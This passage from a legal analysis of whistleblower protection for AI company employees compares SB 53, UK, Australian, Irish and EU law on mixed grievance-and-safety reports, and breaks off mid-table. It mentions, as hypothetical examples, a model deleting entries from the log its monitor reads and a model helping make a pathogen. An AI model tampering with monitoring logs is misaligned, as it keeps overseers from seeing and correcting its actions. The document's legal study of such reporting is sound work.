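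Under the bill, the violation is the failure to respond to such a danger. Sayidali and colleagues describe the bill more broadly, as protecting employees who disclose the danger. If an engineer discovers a danger in the morning and calls a regulator in the afternoon, her employer could argue that nobody had yet failed to respond. The employer could make the same argument about her first report to her manager, which is the report a company ought to want most. A court might not read the bill so narrowly, but Congress could remove the doubt by protecting disclosures of the danger itself.

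Claimants under the bill would probably have a good argument for applying *Sylvester*'s approach to reasonable belief, because the bill sends complaints to the Secretary of Labor, whose review board decided that case.

The U.S. Senate referred the bill to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and it was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It will expire if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

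There are two other routes. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. But the Senate did not bring its version of that bill to the floor, and the watchdog group POGO reported in September that negotiations with the House might be based on the committee's text alone. The negotiators would then have to add the amendment themselves. In the House, a draft AI law from June also included whistleblower protections, Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reports. Its sponsors later split it up. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the package would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. If those rules also replaced SB 53's employee provisions, the wording of the federal protection would matter even more.

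### A dangerous capability that breaks no law

In the earlier example, an engineer finds that an unreleased model gives expert-level help with making a pathogen. Suppose she has repeated the test, and her managers know the result and plan to release the model in three weeks without safeguards. No criminal law or company commitment forbids the release. She writes a dated account of the results and sends it to a public authority.

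| Law | Is her report protected? | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| UK, section 43B | Probably | Whether the matter is within the regulator's remit |
| EU Directive with Article 87 | Probably | Whether the AI Act covers the model |
| SB 53, if she is a covered employee | Probably | Whether she has grounds to expect more than 50 victims |
| California, if she is not a covered employee | Probably not | Whether she can identify a legal violation |
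| New York labour law | Probably | Whether an attack is likely enough |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if passed | Probably | Whether an attack is likely enough |

The assumption that the release breaks no law may be false in the EU, where it would probably breach the duty to mitigate systemic risks. In California, her protection depends on her job. If she came across the result while fixing the company's billing software, she would have much less protection than a colleague on the safety team with the same evidence. Luskin notes that she might still sue for wrongful dismissal under California's common law, which forbids firing people for reasons contrary to public policy. Courts require that policy to be based on legislation, and SB 53 might meet that requirement.

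Her position is weaker if she acts while the model is still in training and she only suspects that it will have the capability, because the harm is then less certain and further away. She would need to explain what her prediction is based on, such as a smaller model's results or a trend across several tests.

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers at OpenAI, recently raised a concern of this earlier kind. They warned inside the company about new model designs that could make AI systems harder to understand or control, according to the Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI fired them in the autumn of 2026. It says they broke its policies on sensitive information and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. They deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company.

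The researchers were probably covered employees under SB 53 because they worked on safety, and the senior colleagues they warned were probably among the recipients the law lists. They also talked to Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, but the law does not list outside safety researchers. The subject of their warnings may not have been covered either. A model whose reasoning nobody can read makes a dangerous plan harder to notice, but it does not kill anyone by itself. They would have to connect the design to a specific catastrophic risk, and the company could reply that the design was still a proposal.

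Two other OpenAI employees gave a more immediate warning. According to a letter from 20 House Democrats, described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026), they told executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. Under SB 53, the employees would have needed grounds to expect a catastrophe, and the break-in was not one. The federal bill would have required them to show only a reasonable belief that the danger was substantial and specific and that the company had not responded appropriately. The executives' reply would have been good evidence that the company's response was inadequate.

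## When a personal grievance is also a matter of public interest

Employees who warn of a danger are often also in a dispute with their employer, sometimes because of the warning. The engineer in the hospital example complained in one email about both the wrong doses and the manager who took her off the project. Whistleblowing laws in the UK, Australia, Ireland and the rest of the EU would generally protect the part about the doses. They differ in how they treat the part about the manager and in whether her anger at him matters.

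### The UK's public-interest test

The UK's 1998 whistleblowing law includes breach of a legal obligation among the wrongs that workers can report. In *Parkins v Sodexho* (2001), an employee had complained that he had to operate a machine without supervision, in breach of his contract. The Employment Appeal Tribunal decided that obligations in a worker's own contract counted as legal obligations, so almost any complaint about a contract could make the worker a whistleblower in law. That status was attractive because whistleblowers can claim unfair dismissal from their first day at work and without the usual limit on compensation.

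The Court of Appeal's *Chesterton Global Ltd & Anor v Nurmohamed & Anor* (2017), the leading judgment on the subject, recounts how Parliament responded. In 2012, MPs considered an amendment to exclude contractual obligations owed only to the worker who complained. The minister, Norman Lamb, opposed it because a breach of one worker's contract can have wider importance, and because the employee in *Parkins* could simply have presented his complaint as a safety matter. Parliament instead added a requirement, in force since June 2013, that workers reasonably believe their disclosure is in the public interest, a term the law does not define.

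### An estate agent's commission

Mohamed Nurmohamed ran the Mayfair office of Chestertons, a London estate agency. In 2013, the company tied its sales staff's commission more closely to each office's profits, and he expected to earn less. He began watching the internal accounts, and in August he told a director that they understated his office's profits, which reduced commission and benefited the shareholders. For example, the accounts included a staff bonus that nobody had received. He later said the false figures came to between £2 million and £3 million across the company and affected more than 100 senior managers. Chestertons dismissed him in October. It accepted that the dismissal was unfair but denied that he was a whistleblower.

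The employment tribunal found that Nurmohamed was most concerned about himself but also had the other managers in mind. It decided that he had reasonably believed his disclosure was in the public interest, without deciding whether the accounts were wrong.

On appeal, Chestertons argued that a disclosure about workers' contracts must serve someone outside the workplace. Public Concern at Work, a whistleblowing charity, argued that the disclosure need only serve one person besides the worker who made it.

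The court rejected both rules. Under the charity's rule, a mistake in one worker's holiday pay would become a matter of public interest as soon as the company hired a second person affected by it. Under the employer's rule, the number of workers affected could never be enough by itself, even if the mistake affected thousands. The court would not rule out that numbers alone could be enough, though it expected tribunals to be cautious.

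It recommended four factors instead, which Nurmohamed's barrister had proposed:

- how many people's interests the disclosure serves;
- how important those interests are, and how much the wrongdoing affects them;
- the nature of the wrongdoing, especially whether it is deliberate;
- how large or prominent the alleged wrongdoer is.

Nurmohamed won. His disclosure concerned over 100 people's pay and an apparently deliberate misstatement of millions of pounds by a well-known company.

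A complaint can therefore serve both the worker and the public. The court's clearest example is a hospital doctor who complains about excessive hours, because tired doctors endanger patients. Similarly, an evaluator at an AI company who objects to working 80 hours a week before a release would benefit from shorter hours herself, but her complaint also serves the public if exhausted staff are missing signs of danger.

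The four factors make it hard to predict who will win. Lord Justice Beatson defended this, quoting the philosopher H.L.A. Hart's warning that rigid rules settle future cases "in the dark", before anyone knows their facts. That is a good reason for judges to prefer flexible tests, but it doesn't help a worker decide whether to speak. The law does make some allowance for her, since she needs only a reasonable belief and can defend it with reasons she thought of later, as long as she held the belief when she spoke.

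### Three more disputes

Miss Okwu worked for Rise Community Action, a small charity for people affected by domestic violence, female genital mutilation or HIV. In February 2018, the charity extended her probation because of concerns about her performance, and she replied with a letter that made five points. Four were about her pension, her payslip, her written terms of employment and the charity's policies. The other was that she had to share a mobile phone and keep a client's sensitive file in an unlocked drawer, which she considered a breach of data protection law. The charity dismissed her a week later.

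The Employment Appeal Tribunal (2019) assessed the worker's points separately. It accepted that four were purely personal, but found it hard to see how her complaint about clients' data could not be in the public interest, even if she had raised it mainly to explain her own performance.

Three of the *Chesterton* factors gave her case little support. The problem affected at most about 25 clients, the employer was tiny, and there was no clear sign that anyone had deliberately broken the law. The importance of confidentiality to these particular clients was still enough to meet the public interest test.

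Okwu still lost when her case went back to the Employment Tribunal. In 2021 the tribunal accepted that her complaint about data was a protected disclosure, but found that it had not materially influenced her dismissal (*Miss G Okwu v Rise Community Action*). The charity had written in its dismissal letter that her recent letter "compounded" the decision, but the tribunal attributed the dismissal to missed targets, her conduct towards her manager and complaints from clients. According to the minutes of the meeting at which her dismissal was decided, the management committee also objected to the way she had written her letter, because her manager had already dealt with most of the contractual points.

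Anyone who sends a mixed report takes a serious risk. The employer can argue that it was reacting to the grievances or the tone rather than the warning, and a tribunal may struggle to tell which.

*Ibrahim v HCA* (2019) is closer to a pure grievance. A hospital interpreter claimed he had lost his job for complaining that someone had defamed him. According to the Whistleblowing International Network's *Ibrahim v HCA International Limited*, the Court of Appeal told the tribunal to consider whether he had reasonably believed his complaint was in the public interest. The number of people affected counts against him, because the reputation at stake was his own. He would have a better case if the defamatory statements were about how he treated patients, since patients need to know whether they can trust an interpreter. But he would have to show that he complained with the public interest in mind,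 and not only to clear his name.

The most recent of these rulings is the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Elena Bibescu v Clare Jenner Limited t/a Jenner's* (2026). Miss Bibescu had told two senior people at work that a Mr Grimes was disqualified from being a company director and did not belong to a professional association. According to Nicholls, in *EAT reviews state of mind element of s43B*, there was friction between her and Grimes, and the original tribunal found that her disclosure served her own interests. Hempsons' *Case Study* explains that the tribunal had focused on her motive rather than on whether she genuinely and reasonably believed the disclosure was in the public interest.

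The appeal succeeded on her claim that the firm had mistreated her for the disclosure, but not on her claim about her dismissal, which the tribunal had attributed to poor performance. Under the *Chesterton* factors, her information could matter to any client or creditor who relied on Grimes, though the tribunal had found that it was already widely available.

Solicitors Journal's *Bibescu v Clare Jenner Limited* concludes that the law may protect even a disclosure driven entirely by a personal grievance, if the worker genuinely believed it was in the public interest. Lord Justice Underhill had leaned towards the same view in *Chesterton*. He thought such a case would hardly ever arise, because someone who believes that a disclosure serves the public usually acts partly for that reason.

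### Australia's mixed reports

Australia's Corporations Act excludes "personal work-related grievances", such as a conflict with a colleague or a decision about a promotion, from protection. But the exclusion applies only "to the extent that" the information concerns such a grievance, so the Act can protect one part of an email and not another.

Australians call such an email a "mixed report". The law firm Macpherson Kelley defines it as a disclosure about a personal work-related grievance that also includes information about a "disclosable matter", meaning a subject the Act covers. The term appears in *RG 270 Whistleblower policies* (2019), a guide by the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) for companies that must have a whistleblower policy. It does not come from the Act. The order in which the reporter raises the grievance and the misconduct makes no difference.

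Some complaints about the reporter's own employment also fall outside the exclusion. The Act can protect them if they have significant implications for the company beyond the reporter, or if they concern a serious offence or a danger to the public. It can also protect a complaint that the employer has punished or threatened the reporter for an earlier protected disclosure.

The hospital engineer's email could therefore qualify on two grounds. The first is that the wrong doses endanger the public. The second is her complaint that her manager took her off the project. If he did so because she had warned him about the doses, that complaint could also qualify, but only if her warning was itself a protected disclosure. The Act recognises directors and senior managers as recipients, but not every supervisor, so if her manager was too junior, her complaint might be an ordinary grievance.

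Australia's rule is more precise than the UK's, but it requires someone to divide the report. This is easy if the engineer writes one paragraph about the doses and another about her manager, but much harder if she writes that he "buried the dosing errors and gave my job to a friend who won't ask questions".

### Ireland and the complaint that concerns one person

Ireland's 2014 whistleblowing law had no public-interest test. It excluded complaints about breaches of the worker's own contract but covered danger to the health or safety of "any individual", which could include the worker who complained.

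Tibor Baranya was a butcher at a Rosderra meat plant. On 15 September 2015, he told his supervisor that he was in pain and wanted a different role. Rosderra dismissed him three days later, saying he had walked off the production line. Baranya claimed he had said that the work was causing his pain, but the company maintained that he had mentioned only the pain. Ireland's Labour Court held that he had expressed a grievance and had not made a protected disclosure.

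In *Tibor Baranya v Rosderra Irish Meats Group Ltd* (2021), the Supreme Court overturned that decision. The Labour Court had followed an official code of practice that wrongly excluded purely personal complaints about health and safety. It also had not established exactly what Baranya said, so the Supreme Court sent the case back. The wording matters because "I'm in pain" reveals no wrongdoing, while "this job is injuring me" suggests that the employer is endangering someone's health.

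Within weeks, the Law Society of Ireland's *proposed amendments to the Protected Disclosures Act 2014* (2021), a letter to the responsible minister, drew the government's attention to the judgment. IRN's *Baranya decision points to need for public interest test in whistleblower law* (2022) argued for a test like the UK's. It quoted one of the judges, Mr Justice Charleton, who had said that the Act did not fit the usual idea of a whistleblower as "a public-minded individual deserving of special protection".

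Ireland's *Protected Disclosures Act 2014* (Law Reform Commission, 2014) instead excludes conflicts with another worker that affect only the reporter, and complaints about the employer that concern the reporter "exclusively". This wording, from the Commission's consolidated text of the Act, has been in force since January 2023.

If Baranya complained today, the result might depend on his medical history. If the job would eventually injure anyone who did it, his complaint would not concern him exclusively, though it probably would if the job hurt him only because of an old injury.

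The word "exclusively" keeps the exclusion narrow, because a complaint falls outside it if even one other person is affected. The Court of Appeal rejected a similar rule in *Chesterton*. The narrow exclusion is less of a problem in Ireland, where the Act separately excludes obligations that come only from the worker's contract.

The Act also presumes that a disclosure is protected, so an employer who calls a report a grievance has to prove that it is one. In a debate published by the Oireachtas (2022), the Irish parliament, senators considered going further with an amendment that would have made it an offence for an employer to make a "wilful and reckless attempt" to pass off a protected disclosure as an interpersonal grievance. The law in force does not include this wording in its grievance exclusion.

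Even honest employers are likely to misclassify some reports. *Our thoughts and insights after 18 months of the new whistleblowing regime*, by the law firm A&L Goodbody, warns that allegations are often "far reaching and multi-layered", and that a manager may mistake a protected disclosure for a routine grievance.

### What EU law lets countries exclude

Ireland's exclusion partly follows recital 22 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), the Whistleblowing Directive. The recital allows member states to send interpersonal grievances that affect only the reporter to other procedures. It defines these grievances as conflicts between the reporter and another worker. Ireland also excludes complaints about the employer that concern only the reporter, which the recital does not mention.

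The difference could matter if an AI company unlawfully read one employee's medical records. Her complaint would be about a breach of EU data protection law, which the Directive covers, and not a conflict with a colleague. But if it concerned only her, the Irish exclusion, as worded, would apply. An Irish court might have to interpret the exclusion narrowly to keep it consistent with the Directive.

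### Does motive matter?

Suppose the engineer whose manager blocked her promotion tells a regulator about the failed test he left out of the risk report, and does so purely to ruin him. Her report is still clearly about a matter of public interest. *Emerging criminal and human rights issues related to whistleblowing* discusses whether someone who reports wrongdoing for selfish reasons should count as a whistleblower.

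Before 2013, UK law would probably have denied her protection because it required good faith. In *Street v Derbyshire Unemployed Workers Centre* (2004), the Court of Appeal held that a worker who spoke mainly out of personal antagonism did not act in good faith, even if she believed what she said. Anthropic's condition about malicious intent could work in much the same way.

In 2013, Parliament stopped requiring workers to make disclosures in good faith to be protected, but it let tribunals reduce an award by up to 25% for bad faith. If the engineer's losses came to £80,000, she would still receive at least £60,000.

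The Court of Appeal found no official explanation for this change in the material it saw. Perhaps the new public-interest test seemed to make good faith unnecessary. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Parliament would not have needed the 25% reduction unless it expected some people to make public-interest disclosures in bad faith.

Another, older argument for the change was that the public benefits from an accurate warning whatever the reason for it, and that a worker who expects her employer's lawyers to examine her motives may stay silent. In 2004, Dame Janet Smith, who led the public inquiry into the murders committed by the doctor Harold Shipman, had recommended dropping the requirement.

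The 25% rule is a reasonable compromise, but it gives employers a financial reason to keep attacking the reporter's character. Ireland and the EU avoid this by making motive irrelevant to protection. Under Recital 32 of the Directive, the requirement of reasonable grounds guards against malicious reports. Australia dropped its good-faith requirement in 2019 and now requires reasonable grounds to suspect wrongdoing.

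US federal law has moved in the same direction. In *Fiorillo v. Department of Justice* (1986), a federal appeals court required a civil servant to have acted primarily from a desire to inform the public in order to be protected. Congress rejected that requirement when it passed the Whistleblower Protection Act in 1989. Since 2012, the law has expressly stated that a disclosure does not lose protection because of the employee's motive. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act's rules on reports of corporate fraud have no separate test of motive either.

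American public employees who rely on the constitutional right to free speech are in a weaker position. In *Connick v. Myers* (1983), a New Orleans prosecutor who objected to being transferred gave her colleagues a questionnaire about transfers, morale, their confidence in supervisors and whether they felt pressure to work on political campaigns. Her boss fired her. The Supreme Court held that only the question about campaigns touched on a matter of public concern, and that this limited interest did not outweigh the disruption her boss reasonably expected. In *Okwu*, by contrast, the complaint about data kept its protection even though the rest of the letter was personal.

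The European Court of Human Rights still considers motive. In *Guja v Moldova* (2008), it held that the right to freedom of expression protected an official who had given a newspaper letters suggesting political interference with prosecutors. The court set out six criteria for such cases, including good faith. Under that criterion, a disclosure motivated by a personal grievance or the hope of gain deserves less protection.

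The European Court of Human Rights kept all six criteria in *Halet v Luxembourg* (2023). Raphaël Halet had leaked tax documents from the accounting firm PwC to a journalist. The Luxembourg courts accepted that he acted in good faith but fined him €1,000, and the European court ruled that the fine violated his freedom of expression.

The Directive draws on this case law but does not adopt its approach to motive. An engineer in the EU who wants revenge is therefore safer if her report falls within the Directive. If the report concerns a danger that no EU rule addresses and no national law covers, she may have to rely on freedom of expression, and her motive could count against her.

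| Legal system | A grievance that concerns only the reporter | Effect of a bad motive |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Protected only if the worker reasonably believes that disclosing it is in the public interest | Compensation may fall by up to 25% |
| Australia | Mostly excluded, but complaints of retaliation can qualify | No loss of protection |
| Ireland | Excluded | No loss of protection |
| EU Directive | States may send conflicts between workers to other procedures | No loss of protection |
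| US law for federal civil servants | Protected only if it reveals a type of wrongdoing or danger the law covers | No loss of protection |
| European Court of Human Rights | Weak claim, because the public interest in the information is one of the criteria | Weaker protection |

### Should the law exclude grievances?

Excluding grievances requires separating them from public-interest disclosures, which is often possible at the extremes. A complaint about a parking space is only a grievance, and an anonymous report of stolen model weights may contain no grievance.

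But sorting personal grievances from matters of public interest can go badly wrong, as the cases above show. Miss Okwu had numbered her five points, and the tribunal still wrongly treated them all as personal. An adjudication officer, the Labour Court and the High Court all ruled against Baranya before the Supreme Court found, six years after his complaint, that the law had been misapplied.

Sometimes the same fact is both a personal grievance and evidence about safety. If a manager removes the hospital engineer from her project for reporting dosing errors, her removal is a grievance and also evidence that the company is suppressing warnings. An investigator who passed that part of her email to human resources would lose some of the safety evidence.

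Supporters of an exclusion also worry that grievances crowd out serious reports. Lamb argued that personal claims cast doubt on the law's effectiveness and credibility, and the government stated in its notes on the 2013 reform that *Parkins* had led to claims that workers would not otherwise have brought. This is a fair reason to limit who can sue as a whistleblower, but a weaker reason for a company's safety team to turn away reports that contain grievances, because someone has to read a report to know whether it contains anything else.

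Some workers also bring grievances under whistleblowing law because they don't qualify for other claims. Miss Okwu had worked for the charity for about three months, and ordinary unfair dismissal claims in the UK then required two years' service. Ireland generally required one year, and Baranya had returned to the plant only about ten weeks before his complaint. If new employees had better protection against ordinary unfair dismissal, fewer would need to present themselves as whistleblowers.

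The remaining premise is that people with something to gain are less reliable. They do have a reason to exaggerate, which an investigator should take into account, but they also have a reason to look closely. Nurmohamed studied the accounts because his income depended on them, and a colleague with a fixed salary might never have opened them.

Even if a grievance makes a report much less reliable, that would rarely justify ignoring a report about a serious danger. Suppose an AI company can check a report for $10,000 and, if the report is correct, prevent $10 million in harm. Checking is worthwhile if the report has more than a 0.1% chance of being correct. If a grievance reduces that chance from 10% to 5%, the company should still check.

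A strict exclusion would also reward retaliation, because an employer could punish a whistleblower and then use her resulting grievance to discredit her. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in the autumn of 2026 now have a personal dispute with the company. If one of them took their warnings about new model designs to a regulator, OpenAI could point to that dispute, even though the firing has no bearing on whether the designs are safe.

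An exclusion for personal grievances is easiest to defend if it covers only complaints that affect nobody except the reporter, and if the employer has to prove that a complaint falls within it. Ireland's law comes closest to this. Some weak claims will get past the exclusion, but tribunals can still reject them if the worker had no reasonable grounds for her belief or if the employer dismissed her for another reason.

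## Sorting a mixed report in practice

Courts separate warnings from grievances long after the event, with lawyers' help, but a company or public authority has to do it when the report arrives. A mistake then can mean that nobody investigates the danger.

### How common are mixed reports?

The best figures come from Whistling While They Work 2, a survey of 17,778 people in 46 public and private organisations in Australia and New Zealand, reported in *Clean as a whistle* (Brown, 2019). Of these people, 5,055 had reported wrongdoing themselves, and 3,604 managers and specialists in areas such as compliance described a case that someone else had reported. Both groups described the most serious case they knew of.

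| Subject of the report | Cases described by reporters | Cases described by managers and specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Only public-interest matters | 20% | 28% |
| Both | 47% | 42% |
| Only workplace matters | 34% | 30% |

Respondents could tick all that applied from a list of 15 types of wrongdoing. The researchers classed five types, including bullying and unfair employment practices, as personal or workplace grievances, and the other ten, such as fraud, as public-interest matters. A case with at least one type from each group counted as mixed. The project's first study, described in *Whistleblowing in the Australian Public Sector* (Brown, 2008), left workplace grievances out of its analysis of whistleblowing. The 2019 survey was the first to show how often the two occur in the same case.

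The 47% probably overstates how many reporters had a personal grievance, because the survey would also count someone who reported fraud and the bullying of a colleague. The organisations that took part were also unusually interested in whistleblowing. Fewer than 6% of the cases involved dangers to public health, safety or the environment, so nobody knows whether AI safety concerns come with grievances as often. But even if the true share were half as large, nearly one report in four would be mixed.

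England's National Health Service (NHS) has more cases but less informative figures. Its staff can take any concern to a "Freedom to Speak Up guardian", and guardians received 37,770 cases in the year to March 2026, according to the National Guardian's Office's *Freedom to Speak Up Case Data* (2026):

| Element of the case | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Patient safety or quality of care | 6,618 | 17.5% |
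| Bullying or harassment | 6,507 | 17.2% |
| Worker safety or wellbeing | 15,367 | 40.7% |
| Other inappropriate attitudes or behaviour | 15,602 | 41.3% |
| Perceived punishment for speaking up | 1,104 | 2.9% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because guardians select every category that applies, as NHS England's *Freedom to Speak Up data collection* explains. They go by what the worker believes, so a case counts under patient safety even if it is unclear whether any patient was at risk.

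These totals do not show how many cases involved both patient safety and bullying, which could be anything from zero to 6,507. NHS England cannot work out the number from the returns it collects, because each organisation submits only a total for each category. It could fix this by also asking how many cases combine patient safety with a complaint about how someone treated the worker.

The rule for reprisals also hides some mixed cases. If a nurse reports a drug error to a guardian and later says her shifts got worse because of it, the guardian should record a second case, even if the first is still open. GSL's *Turning data into intelligence* cites research that found guardians adapt the counting rules to save time for what they see as "proper concerns".

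Still, complaints about other matters did not crowd out reports about patient safety. Patient safety fell from 32.0% of cases in 2017/18 to 17.5% in 2025/26, but the number of such cases nearly tripled, from 2,266 to 6,618. Someone now has to find them among many more cases, though.

Outsiders may not be able to follow the trend much longer. The National Guardian's Office is closing, so its *Annual Report 2025/26 laid before Parliament* (2026) is its last. NHS England's guidance leaves decisions about publishing future data to the teams that own the collection.

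### Taking a report apart

Scotland has an Independent National Whistleblowing Officer (INWO) for its health service, whose guidance deals with mixed reports directly. Under INWO's *The difference between a grievance and a concern*, an organisation must handle the whistleblowing and grievance parts separately, through the procedure meant for each. It must also discuss all the concerns with the person who raised them and explain all the options. Brown adds advice on choosing investigators and protecting the reporter. Together, their recommendations suggest a procedure like this:

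1. Someone outside the reporter's chain of command reads the whole report and keeps an unaltered copy.
2. That person lists the claims separately, with the facts that support each one.
3. They judge each claim on its content, as if it had arrived alone.
4. They send it to people who have the skills to investigate it and no stake in the result.
5. One person stays in touch with the reporter and explains who is handling what.
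6. Someone assesses how colleagues or managers might punish the reporter, before the investigation starts, and keeps checking afterwards.

The hospital engineer's claim about wrong doses should go to people who understand the software and paediatric medicine. Her complaint about being removed from the project should go to an employment investigator who does not report to her manager. But the reviewers and the investigator should both get the date and circumstances of her removal, since these are relevant to both claims.

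Brown suggests that a joint panel could choose the route for mixed cases, with members from, for example, human resources and internal audit or compliance. At an AI company, the panel would also need someone who can read a model's logs. But each additional member is another person who may learn who the reporter is, so a panel of three is probably better than a panel of eight.

When the handler cannot tell whether an issue is a grievance, INWO advises asking what the person wants to achieve, such as a solution for themselves or for patients. The organisation must not record a concern as whistleblowing if the person does not want it to, but it may have to investigate anyway. Investigating anyway is sensible. If a nurse asks only for a transfer because her ward is dangerously short of staff, the patients there are still in danger after she moves.

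Many policies have no such procedure. The *Whistleblowing policy* of East Devon District Council, a local authority in England, separates whistleblowers from complainants by whether they have a personal interest in the outcome. It describes a whistleblower as "a messenger" who need not prove anything, while a complainant "is expected to prove their case". The policy gives no rule for someone who is both. If the council classed the hospital engineer as a complainant because she wanted her project back, it might expect her to prove the dosing errors too, even though the council would be much better placed to investigate them.

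One of INWO's examples of a grievance is a complaint about how a manager spoke to someone who was not following health and safety procedures. That classification is right for the manager's tone, but the handler should still ask why the worker was not following the procedures. If staff never have time to follow them, there is also a safety concern.

### How sorting goes wrong

The simplest mistake is to send the whole report to human resources. Sally McDow was head of compliance at a large Australian energy company when, by her account, other managers asked her to falsify audit findings about the risk of breaking environmental and other laws. After she told her superiors, the company first appointed someone with human resources skills to review the audit report, although it dealt with engineering and legislation. The reviewer dismissed her concerns.

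Brown reports that outside experts later substantiated most of McDow's allegations. The company dismissed her, and in 2017 it settled her reprisal claim after 18 months. Her report was mainly about the audit, so it was not even clearly a mixed one.

Mixed reports are also riskier for the people who make them. In Brown's survey, managers and specialists said that organisations or colleagues had treated the reporter badly in 54% of the mixed cases they described, compared with 34% of all cases. Mixing the subjects is only part of the reason. Reporters accused at least one manager in 82% of mixed reports, compared with 51% of reports that concerned only the public interest. When the researchers analysed several risk factors together, the mixture of subjects still had an effect, but the seniority of the accused mattered more.

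A history of conflict with management did not significantly predict whether management treated a reporter badly. This is some evidence that organisations cause much of the trouble through the way they handle mixed reports, and that reporters are not simply difficult people who would have got into trouble anyway.

Early risk assessment seems to help. Reporters rated how management treated them from 1 (very badly) to 5 (very well). The average was 3.8 if someone had assessed the risks as soon as they reported, 2.8 if this happened only once a conflict began, and 2.5 if it never happened. Some of the difference must arise because well-run organisations both assess risks early and treat people well. Still, an early assessment takes little effort, and reporters knew of one in only 5% of mixed cases, compared with 9% of cases purely about the public interest.

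Splitting a report can lose information even when each part goes to the right team. An engineer might write that her manager stopped her test at 3 pm on Tuesday and removed her access an hour later. An employment investigator may record only the loss of access, and a safety reviewer only the unfinished test, so neither notices that the test was about to produce a bad result. Giving both teams the full report avoids this but also tells the safety reviewer about a private dispute. It is usually better for the person who split the report to read both teams' findings before either team closes its case.

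A grievance can also reveal who wrote an anonymous report. If 40 people know that a company has shortened its tests, a report about the tests alone could come from any of them. But if the report adds that a manager moved the reporter to another team last week, that manager will know who wrote it. The handler should therefore ask the reporter before investigating the grievance, and explain that the safety claim can go ahead without it. Delay can also make the grievance harder to pursue, because witnesses forget and legal deadlines pass.

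People can use a grievance to discredit a concern, whether the grievance is the reporter's or someone else's. In January 2026, OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. According to Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*, OpenAI says she discriminated against a male employee because of his sex, which she denies. If the accusation is true, it is a good reason to discipline her, but it doesn't affect whether the plan was safe. Nor does her objection to the plan show that the accusation is false.

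An employment decision may also come before anyone hears the safety concern. Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI, sued in a California court on 9 June 2026, according to Berg (2026), *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. In Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?*, Kim says that he repeatedly warned executives about the company's chatbot, Grok, and that his supervisor dismissed him before he could give a presentation of his safety findings that he had scheduled for September 2025. xAI had not commented when the article appeared. Whatever the reason for the dismissal, the company could have asked someone else to present the findings.

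### What public authorities accept

People can report a concern outside the company, but most public channels accept only part of a mixed report. The EU's AI Office has three channels. Pingen explains in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* that the whistleblower tool, which opened in November 2025, is for people with a professional connection to a provider, including employees, contractors and shareholders. Any person or organisation can use the complaints tool. The third channel is for companies that build products on someone else's general-purpose model.

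According to Help Net Security, the complaints tool does not cover the duties of general-purpose model providers under Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act, which include assessing systemic risk and reporting serious incidents. It also requires complainants to identify themselves. An employee who used it to report that her company had hidden a serious incident would give up her anonymity and might then learn that she had used the wrong form.

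The whistleblower tool suits her much better. According to the European Commission's *AI Act whistleblower tool*, she can stay anonymous and still answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. AIWI reports that the channel also advises people on whether it is right for them and refers cases outside its remit to the member states. Similarly, the AI Office tells complainants if it cannot handle their complaint and may pass it to a national authority with their consent, according to the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*.

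These tools are not meant to settle employment disputes. An employee whose manager has punished her would normally have to rely on the national law that implements the Whistleblowing Directive. She might do best to send the AI Office only the safety claim at first, because the details of her punishment could identify her to anyone at the company who learns what the report contains.

California's portal accepts reports of critical safety incidents from both developers and the public. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, the Office of Emergency Services "shall review" developers' reports but only "may review" those from the public. The office's annual summary covers only incidents it has reviewed, so it will leave out any public report that goes unreviewed.

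| Channel | Who can use it | Is the reporter's identity protected? | Does an official have to review the report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office whistleblower tool | People professionally connected to a provider | Anonymous if they wish | No express rule, but they can follow its progress |
| AI Office complaints tool | Any person or organisation | Confidential, but not anonymous | The AI Office reviews complaints and says if one is outside its remit |
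| California portal, developers | Frontier developers | Confidential | Yes |
| California portal, public | Anyone | Confidential | No |

California's distinction is defensible because a few developers will send a small number of reports under threat of a penalty, while the public might send thousands of complaints about chatbots. But "the public" also includes a company that an AI agent has attacked and an employee whose employer has decided not to report. The quick first sorting described earlier would let officials find their reports among the rest.

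The portal is also poorly suited to an employee's mixed report. The employee must explain on the form why the incident qualifies as a critical safety incident, which is a difficult legal question even for the developer. SB 53's special protection for safety staff lists the Attorney General as a recipient but not the Office of Emergency Services, so a covered employee who wants to report a danger would be safer writing to the Attorney General.

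New York's Attorney General has opened a confidential portal for workers who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push*. The portal covers conduct that is unsafe but legal, so workers don't have to identify a violation before submitting a report. The Attorney General may not be able to act on such conduct, however, because the legal powers Mondaq lists mostly concern violations of the law.

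### One report with four claims

Suppose a researcher who evaluates models for a large frontier developer sends this account to the compliance office on 9 March. On 2 March, her manager cut the safety tests of a new model from four weeks to six days. On 3 March, during an ordinary programming task, the model deleted entries from the log that its monitor reads. On 4 March, she emailed her manager to object to the shorter tests, and two days later he moved her to another team. He was also rude to her. The company plans to release the model on 16 March.

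The table applies four sets of rules to each claim, as though each set covered her.

| Claim | OpenAI's policy | Anthropic's published policy | SB 53 | UK whistleblowing law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
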